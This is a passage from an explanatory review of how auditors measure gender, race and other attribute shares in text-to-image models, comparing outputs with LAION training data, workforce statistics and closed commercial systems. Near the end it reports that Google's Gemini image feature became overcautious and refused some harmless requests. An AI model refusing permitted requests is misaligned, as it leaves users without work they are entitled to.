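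*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), cites the fall from 25% to 10% in this example to illustrate amplification but doesn't mention the ungendered captions. It also describes the 25% as the share of women in the training set, when it is their share among pictures of engineers. Later, the survey cites the same work to support the claim that biases in these models largely result from amplification, although that work's main finding is that most of the measured amplification disappears when the texts are matched.

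The survey may still be right about engineers. In the full results, only version 1.5 with the prompt for a face produced about 10% women (10.6%). The other seven combinations of model version and prompt produced between 0% and 2.6%, well below even the 10% for ungendered captions. The example shows why the comparison group matters, but it makes the model look better than it usually does with engineers.

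### Occupations left out of the average

Seshadri and colleagues excluded any occupation that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the outputs, because that didn't fit their definition of amplification. Five occupations reversed for every prompt and both versions of the model: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor. Others reversed only for some prompts. With version 1.4 and the prompt for a face, the rule removes 14 of the 62 occupations, and the published average of 10.24 points is for the other 48.

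The removed occupations include some of the largest gaps between training images and outputs. Women made up 30.2% of surgeons in the training images and 82.5% in the outputs, while their share of supervisors fell from 65.2% to 18.3%. The average gap in either direction was about 30 percentage points for the 14 removed occupations, compared with 12 for those that remained.

Including them would raise the average amplification only slightly, to 10.8 points. Amplification measures only distance from an even split, so a change from 30% women to 70% counts as zero. Increases and decreases in imbalance also cancel in the average. An auditor estimating the training share needs the size of the gap between the training and output shares. For this prompt, that gap averaged 16.4 points across all 62 occupations, so an auditor who used the output share to estimate the share in the random training sample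 would have been off by that much on average.

The figures for matched captions are averages of the same kind, so the outputs for any one occupation may differ from its training share by more than the remaining 1.11 points. Changing the training images can also change which occupations reverse, so the rows of the table may not cover exactly the same occupations.

The confidence filter is less of a concern because it applied to both sets of images. It could still distort the comparison if it removed more women than men from only one set, which could happen if web photographs are harder to label than generated portraits.

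### Training captions as prompts

Seshadri and colleagues also removed the mismatch by changing the prompts. They used each of the random training captions as a prompt and generated ten images from it. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points, and most occupations had nearly the same share of women in the outputs as in the training images.

Part of this success comes from captions that gave the person's gender, because the model drew that gender 98.4% of the time. With only the ungendered captions, amplification was 2.05 points, still far below the original 12.57. Both amplification figures differ from zero by more than chance would explain.

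This is good evidence that the model learned the shares in its training data and that ordinary prompts draw on them unevenly. It is less useful to an outside auditor, who would need a representative sample of the training captions to repeat the test. The model had also trained on these exact captions, so it may be less accurate with new wording. Seshadri and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on amplification.

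### Searching by picture instead of caption

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, searched the LAION training data for images of about 150 occupations without using captions. They used CLIP to score how well each image matched a text such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter", and kept the 1.8 million images that scored above 0.27. They then generated 250 images per occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same texts as prompts, and labelled gender in both sets with FairFace's classifier.

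An occupation counted as "reflected" if the output share was within four percentage points of the training share. Otherwise, it counted as "amplified" if the outputs were further from an even split than the training data, or "mitigated" if they were closer. The model amplified the imbalance for 56% of occupations, reflected it for 22% and mitigated it for 22%.

Some of these classifications will be due to chance. With 250 images and a true share of 50%, a perfectly faithful model would fall outside the four-point band about one time in five. But it would fall on either side about equally often, so chance can't explain why amplification was two and a half times as common as mitigation.

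Seshadri and colleagues also tested version 1.5, and one of their four prompts was the same. Applying the four-point rule to their random-caption figures for that prompt puts 44 of the 62 occupations (71%) in the amplified group. The search by picture gave a lower proportion, as expected if gendered captions inflate the caption-based result. But the two studies also used different occupation lists and gender classifiers, so the search method may not explain the whole difference.

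CLIP can also distort the search. Friedrich and colleagues found that it associates images of men more closely with engineering and images of women more closely with caregiving. If CLIP scores images of female engineers lower, fewer will pass the threshold, and the training data will look more male than it is. The outputs would then appear to amplify the imbalance less than they do. The researchers set a low threshold to limit this problem but acknowledged that the search results may still reflect CLIP's bias.

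An occupation's name can also be ambiguous. When the team searched LAION for the face of a dishwasher, they found mostly pictures of the appliance. The model also had difficulty generating dishwashers with faces.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled an entire collection instead of sampling for each occupation. LAION distributes links to images, and some had stopped working, but the team recovered 376 million image-caption pairs, about 91% of the original. An object detector found 277 million people, and discarding those too small to label reliably left 200 million people in 108 million images.

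To label gender, the team ran three vision-language models on a sample of three million detected people. They selected 100,000 examples, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of these to train a smaller classifier. The classifier could also output "unclear", or "mixed" when a box contained people of different genders. It was 97.2% accurate on held-out examples, but these came from the same selection, which left out most of the hard cases. On two other datasets with human labels, it was 95% and 90% accurate, and the team attributes the lower figure partly to errors in that dataset's labels.

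They labelled race in a similar way, but with much less certainty. The classifier's agreement with two human annotators averaged 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.65. More than half of the detected people received the label "unclear". For gender, the classifier labelled about 42% of people as men and 35% as women.

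Girrbach and colleagues used these labels to test whether the shares in the data predict how models behave. They used 2,617 words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", each of which appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the captioned images that showed only men or only women and calculated the share showing women.

They first compared these shares with CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. CLIP doesn't generate images, so they measured how closely it associates each word c with pictures of women and men:

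d(c) = [average similarity of c to women − average similarity of c to men] / standard deviation of all the similarities.

The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with "a picture of a" followed by the word, then counted how many of up to 100 usable images showed women. A usable image showed exactly one person, whose gender a vision-language model could identify. The researchers tested versions 1.1 and 1.4, which were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, and assumed that LAION-5B had a similar mix of concepts to LAION-400M.

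A linear fit on the training-data shares explained 64% of the variance in Stable Diffusion 1.1's shares and 63% in version 1.4's. For one of the CLIP models, it explained 57% to 71%, depending on which pictures of men and women the team used, and the figure was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. A word's association with a gender in the training data therefore predicts much of the difference between words in the model.

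Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That percentage is the variance explained, not the share of their bias that the models inherited rather than added. If a model doubled every word's distance from an even split, turning 40% women into 30% and 60% into 70%, a straight line would explain all of the variance even though the model had amplified every imbalance. The 60–70% result is therefore compatible with any of the amplification figures for the 62 occupations.

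The unexplained variance matters more to an auditor. When the best straight line explains 64% of the variance, its typical error is √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6, times the standard deviation of the shares. The training shares of the 62 occupations have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so an auditor who estimated an occupation's training share from its output share would typically be off by about 13 points. She would also need the line's slope and intercept, which she could learn only from a similar model with searchable data.

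Several things could account for the unexplained variance. A word can acquire a gender association indirectly, by appearing often with another word that has one. The order in which a developer feeds pictures to the model, and how often, could also matter, but testing this would require new training runs. The relationship is slightly curved, but allowing for this explained only one to three more percentage points of variance. The labels contain errors, and using 100 generated images per word adds sampling error of up to about five points. Girrbach and colleagues couldn't reach a conclusion about race because too few words appeared often enough with people labelled as non-white.

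### Why one prompt can't show the overall mix

These comparisons concern prompts that name an occupation or a trait. Teo and colleagues show how much the results of gender-neutral prompts depend on the exact words, so a prompt such as "a person" may not reveal the overall share of women among the people in the training data. They hand-labelled Stable Diffusion images from four gender-neutral prompts, which all began "A photo with the face of" and differed only in the last words.

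| End of the prompt | Share of women |
|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% |
| "one person" | 22.6% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% |
| "a person" | 54.8% |

With roughly 500 images per prompt, chance would typically shift a percentage by no more than about four points in either direction. When the team reused the random seeds with a different prompt, some faces changed gender but kept the same pose. The share of smiling faces also varied between the prompts.

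Teo and colleagues interpret this as a kind of instability in the model. But a faithful model could behave the same way if web captions use "an individual" and "a person" for different kinds of picture, even though the phrases mean nearly the same thing. Nobody compared these four results with the matching LAION captions, so the test can't separate the two explanations. The same doubt applies to occupations. In version 1.4, attorneys were 9.4% female with the prompt for a portrait and 65.1% with the prompt for an attorney at work.

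Even a perfectly faithful model wouldn't reveal the overall share through one prompt. If t(c) is the share of women among pictures with caption c, the overall share is

t = sum over all captions of [fraction of pictures with caption c] × t(c).

A prompt gives the auditor an estimate of t(c) for one kind of caption. She still doesn't know how common that kind is or what the pictures with other captions show. In the engineer example, the prompt corresponds to the ungendered captions, where 10% of the pictures show women. Even if she knew that these captions made up half of the total, the overall share of pictures showing women could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, depending on the pictures in the other half.

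Using more prompts helps only if she knows how to weight them. The unweighted average of the four neutral prompts is 30.6%, but there is no reason to think that the four phrases are equally common in captions, or that together they represent the captions of most pictures of people. The correct weights depend on the training data, which she can't see in a real audit. The experiment with training captions avoided this problem because a random sample of captions already includes each phrase about as often as it occurs in the training data.

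An empty prompt comes closest to sampling the whole collection, but most of the images wouldn't help her count women. In LAION-400M, about 29% of the pictures contain a person large enough to label. If Stable Diffusion's training data has a similar mix and the model reproduces it, she would need to generate about 3,500 images to get 1,000 that show people.

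## Models whose training data are undisclosed

Researchers who studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 could compare the outputs with LAION pictures, though they had to decide which pictures to use. Auditors of most newer generators have no training collection to search. They can still count attributes in the outputs, but they have to compare the counts with something else, such as workforce statistics or counts from another generator.

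### What developers disclose

The table lists what is public about some widely used models. The entries for OpenAI's models come from the company's own documents: a 2022 account of how it prepared DALL·E 2's data, the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. The entry for Meta's generator Emu comes from Hammad and Sowah's *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025).

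| Model | Public information about the training images |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | Parts of LAION, which anyone can search |
| SDXL, Stable Cascade | LAION, according to Hammad and Sowah, but their details describe the first Stable Diffusion |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.2 | Training data not public |
| Emu | 1.1 billion captioned images, then a few thousand selected for quality |
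| DALL·E 2 | Hundreds of millions of captioned internet images, some removed or reweighted |
| DALL·E 3 | Captioned images from public and licensed sources |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | "Diverse datasets", including public internet data and data from partners |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including large image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and websites and give sizes in broad bands, but they don't have to report what share of the pictures has a given attribute. An auditor can count eyeglasses in any public dataset that a summary names, but she usually can't tell from the size bands what fraction of the training data that dataset makes up.

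### Comparing outputs with the workforce

Many audits compare a model's outputs with official statistics instead of its training data. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They wrote five gender-neutral prompts per occupation and generated 20 images per prompt with each model, or 8,000 images in total. The DeepFace software labelled 76.4% of the images as men. In the US workforce figures they used, women make up on average about half of the workers in each occupation.

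| Model | Men in the outputs | Women, compared with the workforce | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 points | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points | 29.1 points |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest model, matched the workforce more closely than version 1.5, the oldest, because it drew more women in jobs that women mostly do. But it also drew 98% of pilots as men, up from 80–88% in the earlier models, and its occupations were on average as far from an even gender split as those of version 1.5.

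Labelling errors can't explain the shortage of women. One of the researchers checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%. Even if DeepFace were wrong that often and every error were a woman labelled as a man, women would make up only 38% of the images.

The gap between a model's outputs and the workforce combines the attribute shift with the effect of the developer's choice of pictures, and researchers can separate the two for a model trained on LAION. Gupta and Brown use a workforce figure of 22% women for surgeons. With one of Seshadri and colleagues' prompts, 82.5% of the surgeons Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew were women. The training pictures account for only eight points of that roughly 60-point gap. An auditor without access to them could measure the total gap but not how much came from each source.

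A model can generate nearly all male scientists even if its training data aren't nearly all male. Women make up between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the generated images, compared with 48% of the workforce category that Gupta and Brown matched to the word. All four models ran at a guidance strength of 7.5, which can exaggerate an imbalance in the training data. Suppose that 40% of a model's training pictures of scientists show women, and that the model generates equal numbers of men and women when it has no prompt. At that strength, the ideal guidance formula would produce fewer than 5% women, though real samplers follow the formula only roughly.

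The reference figures are also uncertain. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (29% women) or a housekeeping cleaner (89%), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. "Scientist" covers physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75%. Smith and colleagues distinguish audits that compare outputs with real-world statistics from those that aim for equal shares. A generator that drew 22% of surgeons as women would pass the first kind of audit and fail the second.

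*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared the racial makeup of three recent models' outputs with US census data. It used 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 images per prompt. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people the most and produced the lightest and most uniform skin tones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census overall but had the widest range of skin tones, so a model can differ greatly from the census without lacking variety. Neither the distance from the census nor the range of skin tones measures a group's share of the training data. The census counts everyone with a given surname, while captions probably mention only the few whom people photograph and write about.

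### Two closed systems with opposite defaults

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested two commercial systems that outsiders can use only through their developers' services: OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Each system generated 400 images for each of four neutral prompts, with default settings. DeepFace found a face in all 3,200 images and labelled its gender.

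| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

If these figures matched the training shares, OpenAI's training pictures of people would be mostly of men and Google's almost entirely of women. The odds that a pictured person is a woman are about 36 times as high for Google's system as for OpenAI's. In LAION-400M, about 45% of the people whom the classifier labelled as men or women were women. If Google's collection were similar, something other than the data would have to multiply the odds by about 18 to produce 93.7%. Google's collection may differ greatly from LAION-400M, but a web-scale set of photographs with 15 women for every man seems unlikely.

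Balestrio suggests that Google may have over-corrected for a male bias in its data, while OpenAI's system stays closer to unfiltered web images. The audit doesn't test this explanation. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the model tended by default to depict people as white, young and female, and that OpenAI changed how it handled prompts in response. This is a reason to doubt the explanation, because it shows that a generator can favour women before its developer corrects for diversity.

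The racial labels in this audit are less convincing than the gender labels. DeepFace classified 96% of Gemini's faces as white, but a separate colour measurement put 71% of the faces generated for the prompt "a person" in skin types III and IV, the middle of the Fitzpatrick scale. Balestrio attributes some of the darker readings to make-up and warm lighting.

### Shares that change with the prompt's sentiment

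In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to identify the cause of a skew from outputs alone. They tested eight open models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-Σ and Playground 2.5, with 47,040 prompts and eight images per prompt. Some prompts come in pairs that contrast a favourable word with an unfavourable one, such as "rich" and "poor".

They argue that if a group were merely scarce in the training data, the model would draw too few of its members whatever the prompt. If the model draws too few of them in images of rich people and too many in images of poor people, they argue, it must have learned to associate the group with poverty. They call the first pattern ignorance and the second discrimination.

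To measure this, they compare a group's output share with a reference share for each prompt in a pair. If p and q are the output shares for the favourable and unfavourable prompts, and p′ and q′ are the reference shares, the size of the deviation is

α = k[(p − p′)² + (q − q′)²],

where k is a weight. Starting from 0.5, the score rises by α when the two deviations have opposite signs and falls by α when they have the same sign. All eight models scored between 0.62 and 0.66, on the side of discrimination.

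This is good evidence that a group's overall scarcity is not the only cause. It doesn't show that the models added the association, because stereotyped captions would have the same effect. Suppose 60% of the pictures captioned "a clever person" show eyeglasses, and 10% of those captioned "a foolish person". A model that matched its training data perfectly would draw eyeglasses at those two rates, so its share of pictures with eyeglasses would change with the sentiment of the prompt. Luo and colleagues also attribute the discrimination to words and groups that occur together in the training data, and conclude that the data contain social stereotypes.

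Nor do the two rates reveal the overall share, which also depends on how common each caption is.

The score also depends on the reference. With a reference share of 35% for both words, 60% is too high and 10% is too low, so the pair counts as discrimination. If the reference were 5%, both shares would be too high, and the same images would count as ignorance. Luo and colleagues use world population figures as the general reference and US labour statistics for occupations. A different choice could move some pairs from one category to the other.

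They also cite PixArt-Σ, because it was trained on a much smaller dataset and still had a similar score. But a small dataset can contain each group in the same proportion as a large one, so this comparison tests the effect of dataset size, not of a group's scarcity within the dataset.

### Filtering and selecting the training pictures

Developers can change the share of images with a given attribute at several points between collecting pictures and showing a user the result. OpenAI described an early one, data filtering, in its account of DALL·E 2. It ran classifiers over the whole collection to remove violent and sexual images. It then trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered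 data produced almost only men.

OpenAI checked the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The possible reasons it gave were that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers were biased.

The change in the caption counts is too small to explain the change in the images of CEOs. If women had been 20% of the CEOs in the unfiltered data and the filter had removed pictures at those rates, their share would have fallen only to 18.6%. Either the filter removed female CEOs more often than women in general, or the model or its sampling settings enlarged the difference. A filter's average effect on a collection can therefore poorly predict its effect on the images generated from one prompt.

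OpenAI then weighted the remaining pictures, much as Choi and colleagues had done, so that the weighted set resembled the unfiltered collection. This reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1%. If this reweighting works, the outputs reflect the attribute's share before filtering, not its share of the files used for training. OpenAI also removed almost a quarter of the dataset as near-duplicates. For DALL·E 3 it loosened its broad filters, partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

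Fine-tuning on a small set of selected images can greatly change a model's outputs. Meta fine-tuned Emu on a few thousand images, fewer than one for every 100,000 in the first stage of training, so they would barely change an attribute's share of the training data. But Meta chose them to change how the outputs look, and if most of the people in them were young, the model could also generate younger people.

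### Rewriting the user's prompt

During DALL·E 2's preview phase, OpenAI introduced a "system level" technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked. It disclosed more about DALL·E 3, for which ChatGPT rewrites the request before the image model receives it. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe more diverse people in these rewrites.

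Hammad and Sowah saw in the responses from OpenAI's programming interface (API) that their DALL·E 3 prompts had been rewritten. The prompt "A Doctor" became a paragraph about a South Asian woman in a clinic. When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the system still rewrote it, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties. They generated 50 images for each of 30 professions, and women were the majority in 28 of the professions. DALL·E 3 drew 82% of surgeons as women, compared with 18% for Emu, 2% for SDXL and none for Stable Cascade.

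Let r₁ be the fraction of rewritten prompts that specify a woman, r₂ the fraction that specify a man, and r₀ the fraction that specify neither. If the image model always follows the prompt, the output share of women is

o = r₁ + r₀g,

where g is the share it draws when the prompt leaves gender open. Only g depends on the mix of men and women in the training pictures. If every rewritten prompt specifies a gender, r₀ is zero and the count measures ChatGPT's choices alone. An auditor who can read the rewritten prompts could set aside those that specify a gender, but the rest will still be much longer and more detailed than the prompt she wrote.

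Rewriting prompts to change one attribute can also change another. Luo and colleagues asked SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, for a tennis player and got 51% women. When they specified race, the share was 56% for white players, 40% for Black, 35% for East Asian and 22% for South Asian. A provider that added these four descriptions to prompts equally often would reduce the share of women to 38% without mentioning gender.

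Systems may also use information that the auditor didn't type. When Hammad and Sowah used a Pakistani phone number to ask Emu for a politician through WhatsApp, 86% of the images contained a Pakistani flag. The flags were Ghanaian when they used a Ghanaian number.

### Tuning, refusals and blocked images

The best-known example of a correction that went too far comes from Google's chatbot Gemini. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained why Google had paused Gemini's images of people three weeks after launching the feature. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Hammad and Sowah mention images of Black men as Nazis. An auditor who treated such images as evidence about the training photographs would have wrongly concluded that the photographs showed Black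 Nazis. Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the image model, the prompts or both.

He adds that the system had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Refusals leave gaps in an audit. If a system accepts "a teacher" but often refuses when the prompt specifies the teacher's race, the auditor can't tell whether it would have drawn that teacher well.

OpenAI says that classifiers reject some requests to ChatGPT Images 2.0 before generation and that a second model can block finished images. Blocking changes a group's share of the images only if it removes a larger fraction of one group's images than another's, and for ordinary portraits the change would probably be small. For example, if 60% of the images showed women and the second model blocked 5% of those and 1% of the others, women would still make up 59% of the images the auditor received.

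### Choosing among finished images

A provider or user can also set the share of images with each attribute after generation. In *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this without access to the model's weights or knowledge of its usual output shares. To return m images, the method draws a list of m attributes at random from the target distribution. It then generates and labels images until it has one for each entry on the list, and returns only those.

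Suppose the target is eyeglasses on 50% of faces and the generator produces them on 18%. For each image it returns, the method picks "with" or "without" by a coin toss, then generates faces until one matches. A face with eyeglasses takes 1/0.18, or 5.6, attempts on average and a face without them takes 1/0.82, or 1.2, so the overall average is 3.4 attempts per returned image. If the generator produced the attribute on only one face in a thousand, the average would be about 500.

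Jiang and colleagues prove that the returned attributes follow the target exactly, whatever the generator's own shares, as long as the generator can produce everything on the list. An auditor who sees only the returned images therefore cannot infer the generator's output share from the count, and so cannot infer the training share either. PriSampler hid a share by altering the denoising steps, but this method can hide it for any generator that somebody can run repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues also describe a version that makes fewer attempts but meets the target only approximately, so the count could still depend partly on the original share.

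Within each group, the method preserves the generator's usual distribution. If a provider used it to equalise the numbers of men and women, the auditor could still learn how often the generator gives eyeglasses to each. She would get the same kind of information by steering towards gender with an exact sampler. Jiang and colleagues designed the method for users, but a provider could run it on its own servers without telling anyone.

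### Tests open to an outsider

An auditor can reword the prompt and see whether the share of women in the outputs changes. For GPT Image 1.5, the share ranged from 0.8% to 72.5% across four near-synonymous prompts, so its provider does not enforce the same gender split for all of them. Gemini's range of 86.5% to 99.5% is harder to interpret, because skewed training data, tuning and a fixed target could each produce a steady majority of women.

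An auditor can also prompt for the missing attribute. If a system draws convincing male nurses on request, inability doesn't explain their absence from its default images. A system may also draw one pairing but fail when the roles are reversed. Luo and colleagues found that models could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife but not an East Asian husband with a white wife, which suggests a learned association between role and race.

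An auditor could detect some forms of balancing from the variation between batches. If a system returns four images at a time and each has an independent 50% chance of showing a woman, on average one batch in eight will be all women or all men. Finding no such batch in 100 would be strong evidence of a quota. This test would not detect the method of Jiang and colleagues if the method's target were independent draws, because it would then reproduce the natural variation as well as the average.

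When a developer offers the same model both as a download and through a service, the auditor can run both with the same prompts and settings. Since the weights are the same, any difference must come from what the service adds, such as rewriting or blocking. If the shares match, she can be more confident that the service adds nothing that affects them, but she still can't separate the effects of training and fine-tuning, because both shaped the weights. The comparison only works with a single model. Gupta and Brown ran Stable Diffusion on their own computer and GPT-image-1 through OpenAI's API, with different image sizes, so the differences they found could come from the models, the service or the settings. Two services can also give different results for the same model, as OpenAI's testers found with DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and through the API.

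Repeating the same prompts over time can reveal an unannounced change in a service. Hammad and Sowah found that 82% of the doctors and surgeons in DALL·E 3's images were women, whereas an earlier study at Charles Sturt University found 29.7% among its images of medical students and pharmacists. Hammad and Sowah suspect that OpenAI changed the system between the two studies, but the studies used different prompts, which could also explain the gap.

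Comparing successive models does less to separate the effect of training data from other causes. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators and point out that a new release usually changes the training data, tuning, filtering and architecture at once. The direction of a trend can also depend on the labeller. Across three versions of Midjourney, automated scores showed generated faces' advantage in attractiveness over photographs falling from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations, while human ratings showed it growing from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

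A comparison is more informative when the models share a known starting point. Three faster models derived from SDXL all matched Luo and colleagues' reference shares less closely than SDXL did, scoring between 85.8 and 87.8 out of 100, compared with 89.3 for SDXL. SDXL's original training data can't explain the difference, because all four models build on it. The difference must come from the process that made the models faster, including any images used in it, or from the way they generate images.

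Similar outputs from separately developed models are weaker evidence about their training data than they look. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families using 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs. The models produced similar shares of women across 2.3 million usable images. Similar training images from the web could explain this, but so could similar text encoders, which turn prompts into numbers. Smith and colleagues note that developers often reuse text encoders from earlier projects, along with any associations those encoders have already learned.
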